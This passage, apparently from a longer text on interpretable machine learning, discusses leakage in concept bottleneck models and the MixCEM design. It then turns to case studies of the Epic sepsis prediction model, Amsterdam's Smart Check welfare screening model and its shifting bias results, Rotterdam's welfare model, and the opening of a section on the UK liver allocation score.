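- On familiar images, correcting every concept raised the plain CBM from 77.0% to 89.3% and the CEM from 80.1% to 90.6%.
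- On noisy images, the plain CBM again reached 89.3% with every concept corrected, but the CEM rose only from 32.9% to 75.3%.

The plain CBM gets the same result on both because a correction replaces a score with exactly 1 or 0. Once an expert has corrected every concept, nothing from the photograph reaches f, so noise can't affect the answer. In the CEM, a correction sets p to 1 and selects c⁺, but the CEM computes c⁺ from the noisy photograph, so its values may be unlike any that f received in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. When they plotted the CEM's embeddings for the bird photographs, noisy and clean images formed separate groups, even with every concept corrected.

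One proposed minimum standard for corrections is that, after an expert has corrected some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. A less accurate model would do better if it ignored the photograph and used only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, every earlier bypass design tested failed to meet this standard.

Developers therefore face a trade-off when deciding whether to add a bypass. Without one, missing concepts reduce accuracy on every image, including the familiar ones that make up most of a model's work. A bypass restores that accuracy, but the model may then respond poorly to an expert's corrections when the images change. Tests on familiar images show the gain in accuracy but not this problem.

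The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets' own labels, not from experts, and a full set of labels for a bird almost identifies its species. A birdwatcher looking at a noisy photograph would sometimes be wrong or unable to tell, so corrections would probably help less in practice.

### How MixCEM limits the bypass

The researchers' own design, MixCEM, reduces the bypass when the model is unsure about a concept. Each concept has two fixed embeddings, one for present and one for absent, which are the same for every photograph. MixCEM adds an image-specific part r to each, scaled by a gate:

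$$c^{+} = \bar{c}^{+} + (1 - H(p))\, r^{+}(x)$$

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. On a clear photograph, the model might give a 99% probability that the breast is black. H is then about 0.08, so the gate lets through 92% of the image-specific part. If noise lowers the probability to 60%, H is 0.97 and only 3% gets through. A correction then selects an embedding almost the same as the fixed one, much as in a plain CBM.

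Training prepares the model to work without the bypass. Part of the training objective rewards correct answers based only on the fixed embeddings and true concepts. Training also switches off the image-specific parts at random. After training, the developers adjust the concept probabilities on separate data so that they better reflect how often the model is right.

On the animal photographs with 9 concepts, correcting every concept raised MixCEM's accuracy from 88.7% to 98.0% on familiar images and from 16.7% to 83.7% on noisy ones. The researchers reported that its largest improvement over the CEM on the noisy images was about 48%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 6 concepts, correcting every concept raised MixCEM's accuracy from 35.5% to 69.2% on familiar images and from 11.8% to 62.5% on noisy ones. MixCEM usually met the minimum standard, but not on CIFAR-10, where another AI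 model had supplied the concept labels and many were probably wrong.

The gate helps much less when the user makes no corrections. On the bird dataset with 22 concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels cut MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the CEM. Someone still has to notice that the photographs have changed and then check the concepts. If the noise also prevents the expert from recognizing a concept, nobody can correct it, and some of the bypass may remain.

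The gate also depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. This held for noise, but a model can be confident for a bad reason, such as a shortcut. In one test, the background was correlated with the species in the training photographs, but this correlation did not hold in the test photographs. With an incomplete list of concepts, MixCEM still did better than the other designs, and with every concept corrected it scored more than 10 points higher than a version of the CEM trained to use corrections. With the full list and no corrections, however, ProbCBM, which relies on fixed embeddings, was more accurate than MixCEM on the test photographs.

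### Whether some leakage is harmless

Espinosa Zarlenga, the MixCEM study's first author, defended leakage in June 2026. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. He calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a training objective that rewards the right answer when every concept has its true value.

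His main example is a model that uses 500 unnamed numbers alongside the 22 bird concepts. It identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for a CBM trained to avoid leakage, and predicted the concepts about equally well. He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, almost as many as two leak-free models trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra objective, the overlap was only 2.0.

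This shows that the leaky model uses the named concepts sensibly, but not that they account for most of its answers, since the 26-point gain must come from information beyond the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model with the same list could explain no more. That is true for explaining what makes a bird a red-winged blackbird, but not for explaining a mistake. If a leak-free model gets the bird wrong, the concept scores and the weights fully account for its answer, whereas the cause of the leaky model's mistake may lie in the 500 numbers that nobody can read.

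He accepts that distribution shift and shortcuts are legitimate worries, but treats them as general problems of neural networks and does not try to answer them. This is reasonable for shortcuts, but leakage poisoning is more specific to concept models, because an ordinary image classifier has no concepts for an expert to correct.

In October 2026 he and four co-authors showed in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) that his two conditions are not enough. They proved that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come arbitrarily close to meeting the first, and corrections can still make its answers worse by any amount. This can happen because f learns to work with g's mistakes. Suppose g often misses the red patch in shaded photographs, and f has learned that "no red on the wing" together with a certain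 pattern in the unnamed numbers means a red-winged blackbird. If a birdwatcher changes the "no" to "yes", the unnamed numbers stay the same. f then receives a combination that was rare or absent in training, and its answer may get worse.

Corrections are most likely to increase a model's error when an expert corrects only a few concepts, as a busy expert would. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Even with the training objective from June, 91.2% of these sequences at some point raised the model's average loss, a measure of its error, above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the loss reduced this to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The increases were small on average, and the penalty reduced their size by more than nine tenths. But they occurred on ordinary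 bird photographs without added noise, so corrections can increase error even on familiar images.

Park's design from November 2026 avoids the bypass by passing only yes-or-no concepts to f, which leaves no decimals that could carry extra information about the species. Park reports no leakage. Models restricted to yes-or-no concepts usually lose some accuracy, and Park's model compensates by learning which concepts go together. It sorts birds into hidden types, such as "black all over", and each correction changes how likely each type is. Suppose two types are equally likely, and a black crown has a probability of 90% in one and 10% in the other. Once the birdwatcher confirms a black crown, the first type is nine times as likely as the second, and the model also raises its estimate that the throat is black.

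On the birds with all 112 concepts, five corrections brought this model to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a yes-or-no CBM that treats the concepts as unrelated. It also handled mistaken corrections better, provided it was given their expected rate. These gains depend on a good list of concepts. If the list leaves out wing colour, no correction can give this model information about the red patch.

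## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in other illnesses. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which built a model to warn staff which patients were about to develop sepsis. The first version was simpler than almost any model discussed so far, and it did badly in several independent tests, mostly for reasons that its formula does not show.

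### A simple formula with few readers

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It gives each recorded value for a patient, such as heart rate, a fixed weight and adds up the weighted values to get the log odds of sepsis. "Penalized" means that training discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in its data. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the inputs as demographic facts, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software recalculates the score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alert, and Epic recommends one between 5 and 8.

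Epic trained the model on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. Hospitals that already used Epic's software could add the model, and they had a reason to want one because federal agencies judge them on sepsis. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Little published evidence showed how well it worked.

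Epic did not publish the model's formula, and patients and most researchers could not see it. But the company maintained that administrators at hospitals that bought the model could see the full formula and its inputs, as MedCity News reported in *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Researchers at the University of Michigan also complained that vendors' performance documents were confidential and that no independent reviewer had checked them.

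### The Michigan test

Those researchers, led by Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, published their own test in June 2021, covering 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan's university hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and counted only the scores a patient received before meeting those criteria. The model's AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

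With alerts at a score of 6, the results per 1,000 hospitalizations were:

| Group | Number per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sepsis | 66 |
| Alert | 181 |
| Alert and sepsis | 22 |
| Alert but no sepsis | 159 |
| Sepsis but no alert | 44 |
| Alert and sepsis, but no timely antibiotics | 5 |

"Timely" meant before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it, so staff had treated 17 of the 22 in time anyway. An alert might have helped the other five, and the model flagged about 38 patients for each of them. These five are 7% of all patients with sepsis. MedCity News mistook that 7% for the share of cases missed by clinicians that the model caught, but that share must have been higher.

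False alarms also take up staff time. Anand Habib, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the study, described a patient with a lung disease who set off sepsis warnings two or three times a day because he was short of breath and his heart was racing. These alerts were easy to explain from the inputs, but being able to explain them did not prevent more.

Epic objected to the threshold in a statement to Jercich, quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that a score of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while doctors and nurses on a ward need a higher one. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, which is the five per 1,000 in the table. Epic is right that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also add to the 44 missed cases and leave the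 AUC unchanged, and 6 is within the company's own recommended range.

The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. Epic had used hospital billing codes. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

### Tests at other hospitals

Epic defended the model by citing the study by Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic. The researchers had tested the model on 8,206 hospitalizations in Colorado, using billing codes to define sepsis. Its AUC was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the Epic model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

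A later study covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Of the 5,433 patients with sepsis, 41% had an alert at some point, but the model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

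Alerts from such a model can still help. In a randomized trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, emergency patients flagged by the model got antibiotics significantly faster when doctors and pharmacists saw the alert than when it was hidden. The trial tested the alert together with a procedure for responding to it, whereas the Michigan study tested the score alone.

### What the weights would have revealed

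Because the sepsis labels came from billing codes and hospitals differ in how they bill, the model learned, as Wong put it, which patients a hospital would bill for sepsis, rather than which patients had it. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed might appear in the training data as healthy. A reader couldn't find these problems in the model's weights, which would look much the same with good or bad labels, and would need the documentation of how Epic built the training data.

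The model's inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a feverish patient has log odds of −3.5, or a score of 3, and an antibiotic order adds 1.2. Her score rises to 9 and sets off an alert, just after her doctor has decided to treat her for an infection. Someone reading the formula could have spotted this weight, as doctors spotted the asthma term in the pneumonia model. Epic says administrators at every customer could look at it, yet the model stayed in use at hundreds of hospitals.

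Even so, the weight alone would not show how much the model relied on doctors' suspicions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan by changing which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
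| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff also ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. About 5% of all the patients had sepsis, so a flagged patient was no more likely to have it than anyone else.

The antibiotic input explains only part of the Epic model's last drop in AUC, from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple logistic regression that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that is a fair guide, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and removing the antibiotic weight would not have produced a good early warning.

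Timing would have been a problem for any model. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, partly because American quality rules reward early treatment. An alert can therefore come before the patient meets the criteria but after staff have acted. The antibiotic weight is a hint of this, but measuring how late the alerts were requires time-stamped records.

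Version 1 used the same weights at every hospital, so reading them could not show where the model would do worse, such as on a cancer ward in another state. To find that out, hospitals had to compare the model's scores with outcomes among their own patients. The Michigan team found the model's main faults this way, and the method works equally well on an opaque model.

If the model missed a patient's sepsis, a hospital with the formula could list exactly what had kept her score low, perhaps including the lack of an antibiotic order. To explain why the score was wrong, the hospital would also need Epic's account of the labels and a timeline of her care.

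### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that uses boosted trees, an opaque kind of model, instead of a readable one. The new version also defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and worsening organ function, instead of billing codes. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). Hospitals can now train the model on their own records.

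Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 did better at all four:

| Measure, range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

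When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had acted, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The improvement is real, but the trees may not be the cause, since Epic changed the label and added local training at the same time. The right threshold also still depends on local conditions. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

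Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 under the CDC's to 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's. At the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model flagged 212 of every 1,000 patients. Of those flagged, 24 had sepsis, and the model missed another 5 patients who did. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment. However, under Sepsis-3 the AUC dropped to 0.75 when they counted only scores up to the first lactate order.

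In August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, while 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### Duke's Sepsis Watch

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, in use there since November 2018, is also opaque. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence as they arrive. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, although Duke had trained the network on its own patients in North Carolina five years earlier.

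This is good evidence that an opaque model can keep its accuracy in a new place, but much weaker evidence that a neural network predicts sepsis better than a logistic regression. The Michigan AUC of 0.63 comes from hospitalized patients, while most emergency patients go home, and it is easier to rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle than above another very sick patient. In Dutta and colleagues' study, version 2 of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues also cite an emergency-department study in which Epic's original regression reached 0.77. Valan and colleagues did not run Epic's model on the Ohio patients, so nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is due to the type of model.

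The AUC also doesn't show how differently the network performed across the Ohio sites. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports results with thresholds set so that 20% of alerts were correct. At those thresholds, the network caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at the department with the highest AUC.

Duke's definition of sepsis requires an order for a blood culture, and Sepsis-3 as Wong and colleagues applied it requires both a culture and antibiotics. If no doctor suspects an infection and orders these, the patient counts as not having sepsis. A correct alert for such a patient would count as a false alarm, although the main purpose of an early warning is to find patients whom doctors have missed.

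## Amsterdam's welfare screening model

The city of Amsterdam chose an interpretable model, called Smart Check, to screen welfare applications. It showed the model to advisers and journalists, whereas few people outside Epic and its customers had read Epic's sepsis formula. The city also checked Smart Check for bias before and during live use. The model still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the disadvantaged groups changed from one test to the next, for reasons nobody has established.

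### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and make unannounced home visits. The investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

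The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the applications with real errors. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main purpose was to keep applicants out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. It also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal in which the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly based on an algorithm's risk profiles.

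Smart Check was an EBM, the additive model with one readable curve per input. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. An application scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page, one employee there would check whether it needed investigating, a second would investigate, and someone in another department would make the final decision.

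The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether city staff had judged a case "investigation worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation. If staff had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to flag that group more often.

### The first test

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports analysed the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely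 to wrongly flag men than women.

The city had also tested its caseworkers in the same way, which is unusual. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

Nationality was not an input, so the difference must have come from other inputs correlated with it. Removing a sensitive column does not prevent this, and reading the 15 curves does not reveal it, because no curve has nationality on its axis. The city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group.

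### Four measures of the same bias

Whether those counts amount to unfairness depends on what one divides them by. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
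| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose the second measure, the "false positive share", to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last because it saw that measure as mainly about efficiency.

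The measures disagree partly because the groups had different base rates. The percentages in the table imply that city staff judged about 47 of every 100 Dutch applicants and 60 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants worth investigating. Suppose that in both groups a model flagged half of the applications that were worth investigating, and 64% of its flags were right, so every 64 correct flags came with 36 wrong ones.

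- Among 100 Dutch applicants, the model makes 23.5 correct flags and about 13 wrong ones. The wrong flags fall on the 53 people not worth investigating, or 25% of them.
- Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it makes 30 correct flags and about 17 wrong ones. These fall on only 40 people, or 42% of them.

This imaginary model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 28% more often on the city's measure, close to the 30% that worried the city. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general formula in 2017, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts:

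$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

The third measure in the table, FPR, is the false positive rate. The base rate is p, PPV is the share of flags that are right, and FNR is the share of true cases the model misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states that all three measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

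The theorem rules out an imperfect model that is equal on all the measures when base rates differ. It does not imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A perfect model would have no wrong flags in either group, and the gap in flagging rates would shrink from 18 points to 13, so every gap in the table would be smaller.

Mathematics cannot settle which measure of fairness a city should use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false positive rates matter most for decisions such as detention, where a mistake deprives an innocent person of liberty. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, because they conflict with giving a score the same meaning for everyone. Amsterdam's choice is easy to defend because the model's mistakes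 send investigators into people's homes. But the base rates in this argument come from the judgement of city staff. If staff were too quick to find fault with foreign applicants, part of the difference between 47% and 60% is due to bias, and no measure calculated from the same labels could detect it.

### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose staff had judged 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 60 as about 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.125, which gives totals of 55 and 45. Weights of 1.1 and 0.9 would give the Western group the same totals. In the weighted training data, 55% of each group would then be labeled worth investigating, and the model would be less likely to learn to raise its score for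 inputs that correlate with a non-Western nationality.

The reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants on the data from the first test. The city found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city stated in the public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Because nationality was not an input, reweighting could only work by changing the curves for other inputs, and those curves apply to everyone. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap, which the city had not checked for. The share of flags that were wrong was already higher for Dutch applicants, and that gap also grew substantially.

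Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, no better off. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had rejected the project in March 2022. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

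### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but the city's own pages give April as the start.

The bias had reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Smart Check also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been.

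The team asked for about 12 more months to refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Screening went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch applicants but had not corrected it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this outcome "a bit like no decision". His complaint is reasonable, although the pilot produced no evidence that the model would have been fairer.

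### What a score of 0.56 meant

One likely fault, a threshold set too low, is easy to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", because they came from people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. In ordinary screening, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports considers the low threshold unsurprising, given the data used to set it.

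A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Assume that exactly 50% of the training cases and 7% of real applicants are worth investigating, and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% probability in the training data. The odds at that score are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. The odds before looking at any input were 0.50/0.50, or 1 to 1, so the applicant's details multiplied the odds by 1.27. Among real applicants, the starting odds are only 0.07/0.93, or 0.075 to 1. Multiplying these by the same factor gives

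$$\frac{0.56}{0.44}\times\frac{0.07}{0.93}\approx 0.096, \qquad \frac{0.096}{1+0.096}\approx 0.09$$

An applicant who only just reached the threshold would therefore have about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. An applicant would need a score of about 0.94 for that chance to be 56%.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Amsterdam. The 7% is the share of applicants that caseworkers flagged, and they may have missed some cases and flagged others without good reason. The calculation also assumes that applicants worth investigating look the same in both sets of data, and that the other applicants do too. But caseworkers had picked the training cases because something looked wrong, so the honest applicants among them probably looked more suspicious than honest applicants in general.

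In an EBM, the correction would change only the baseline b, the log odds before any input is counted, and leave all 15 curves as they were. The baseline is about 0 when half the training cases are positive, and it should be about −2.6 for a base rate of 7%. Someone who knew the 7% figure could have noticed the problem by reading the model, but the model itself doesn't contain the base rate among real applicants. The same correction works for an opaque model if its scores are probabilities.

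However, the base rate probably does not explain the whole decline. The first test also used real applications, so a threshold that was too low should have caused similar problems there. Lighthouse Reports says it is difficult to determine why the model performed worse in the pilot.

### Two verdicts on the pilot

The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and reduced false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

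Part of the disagreement may come from different comparisons. When Lighthouse Reports writes that performance "substantially worsened", it compares the pilot with the model's earlier tests, whereas the city compared the model with its caseworkers. A model can do worse than it did in testing and still do slightly better than the people it replaces.

"Fewer false positives" can also mean either a smaller number of wrong flags or a smaller share of all flags. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 110 of the 1,600 applications, 60 of them wrongly, and the model flagged 160, 80 of them wrongly. The number of wrong flags would rise by a third, but their share of all flags would fall from 55% to 50%. The city's stated goal for the pilot was to reduce the share. The result would also depend on whether the evaluators counted flags before or after the enforcement employee's first check, which was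 meant to remove mistaken ones.

It is also unclear whether the city had a good comparison between the model and its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Both accounts could be true if staff saw the model's label before they reviewed an application, because their reviews would then not show whom they would have flagged on their own. In that case, the city had to compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

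A sample of 1,600 applications is too small to measure the bias precisely. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22% more often, a gap of 2.2 percentage points, but the margin of error would be about 3 points either way. "Inconclusive" is a fair description of a gap like this. Because the city had promised to rule out discrimination, an inconclusive result was also a good reason not to continue.

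### What a readable model contributed

Because Smart Check used few inputs, outsiders could more easily object to particular ones. The Participation Council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor, and the developers removed year of birth. Journalists could enter the details of an invented applicant and see how the model scored her. Such scrutiny is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems in use at public agencies.

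The most important findings, however, came from counting outcomes, which does not require a readable model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so the newsroom sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. The newsroom would have needed the same totals to test a neural network. The early stop also depended on these counts, and on officials who had decided beforehand that bias would end the project. Amsterdam chose an EBM as part of this general openness, so it is hard to say how much the EBM itself contributed.

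The EBM's curves could not be used to explain why the bias reversed. The reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants on the earlier applications, but it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often in the pilot. If the city didn't change the model between the two tests, the curves were identical in both, and something else must have caused the difference. The mix of applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023. Investigators may have judged flagged cases differently once the consequences were real. Chance may also have affected both results.

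Separating these causes would require the individual records, and perhaps a second opinion on a sample of the investigators' decisions. When the city reran parts of its own analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results differed from those it had published.

A woman wrongly flagged by Smart Check could in principle have received an exact list of what raised her score, such as two registered addresses and an earlier benefit claim. The list might have helped her correct a mistake in her file, but she would not have learned from it that the model was trained only on data about people the city had already investigated, or that it was wrongly flagging more women than men that summer.

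### Rotterdam's opaque model

Rotterdam used an opaque model for a similar purpose until 2021. The model, which consisted of boosted trees with 315 inputs, selected existing welfare recipients for the city to re-examine. It prompted 22% of fraud investigations in 2019. Lighthouse Reports found that it discriminated against vulnerable groups.

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, asked which of its dangers better explanations could have reduced. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, used a method from safety engineering. They mapped who controlled what in the whole process, including consultants, investigators and the complaints team, and looked for places where a necessary action could be missing, late or harmful. They then assumed the best possible explanation tools and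 asked what these could do about each hazard:

| Hazard | What explanation tools could do |
|---|---|
| Biased data and unsuitable inputs | Little, because people have to judge which inputs are acceptable |
| Staff cannot interpret or challenge the scores | Help staff understand the model, though only in part |
| The city does not tell recipients that a model selected them | Nothing, because this is a decision about procedure |
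| Recipients complain late or not at all | Suggest what they could do to lower their score |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have cleared | Little, because the city has to change the model or its rules |

Explanations could plausibly reduce only the second and fourth hazards, and the number of inputs made even this difficult. With 315 inputs, there are 49,455 possible pairs, far too many to check for groups that the model treats badly. When the researchers generated counterfactual explanations, some required changing as many as 70 inputs, which is useless advice for a welfare recipient.

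Buszydlik and colleagues conclude that an interpretable model would not have removed all the hazards either. One of their reasons, that nobody could make sense of even a simple logistic regression with 315 inputs, does not apply to Smart Check, which had 15. Their other reason is that several of the hazards arise before or after the model makes its calculation, and this does apply. Amsterdam also trained its model on the judgements of its own investigators. If Smart Check flagged an applicant, investigators cleared her, and she later applied again with much the same details, an unchanged model would probably have flagged her again, even though anyone could read the reasons for the flag.

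The study is based on documents and describes what could have gone wrong, so it does not show how often each hazard led to harm. Some of the hazards did occur. Rotterdam did not tell recipients when the model had selected them, and the city investigated some people several times while the model was in use.

According to a Dutch news report, van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by public bodies, whether or not the algorithms are interpretable, and there is strikingly little evidence that they work.

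## The UK liver allocation score

Transplant doctors have too few donor livers and must choose between patients somehow, whereas Amsterdam could drop its model and investigate fewer people. In 2023, about 700 people in the UK were waiting for a liver, and 69 had died waiting in the previous year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Since March 2018, a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score has ranked adult patients for most livers from brain-dead donors. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, built the score from regression models with readable coefficients. For several years patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score, and it ranks many young adults behind older people who are less ill, but no single coefficient shows either problem.

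### Survival with a transplant minus survival without one

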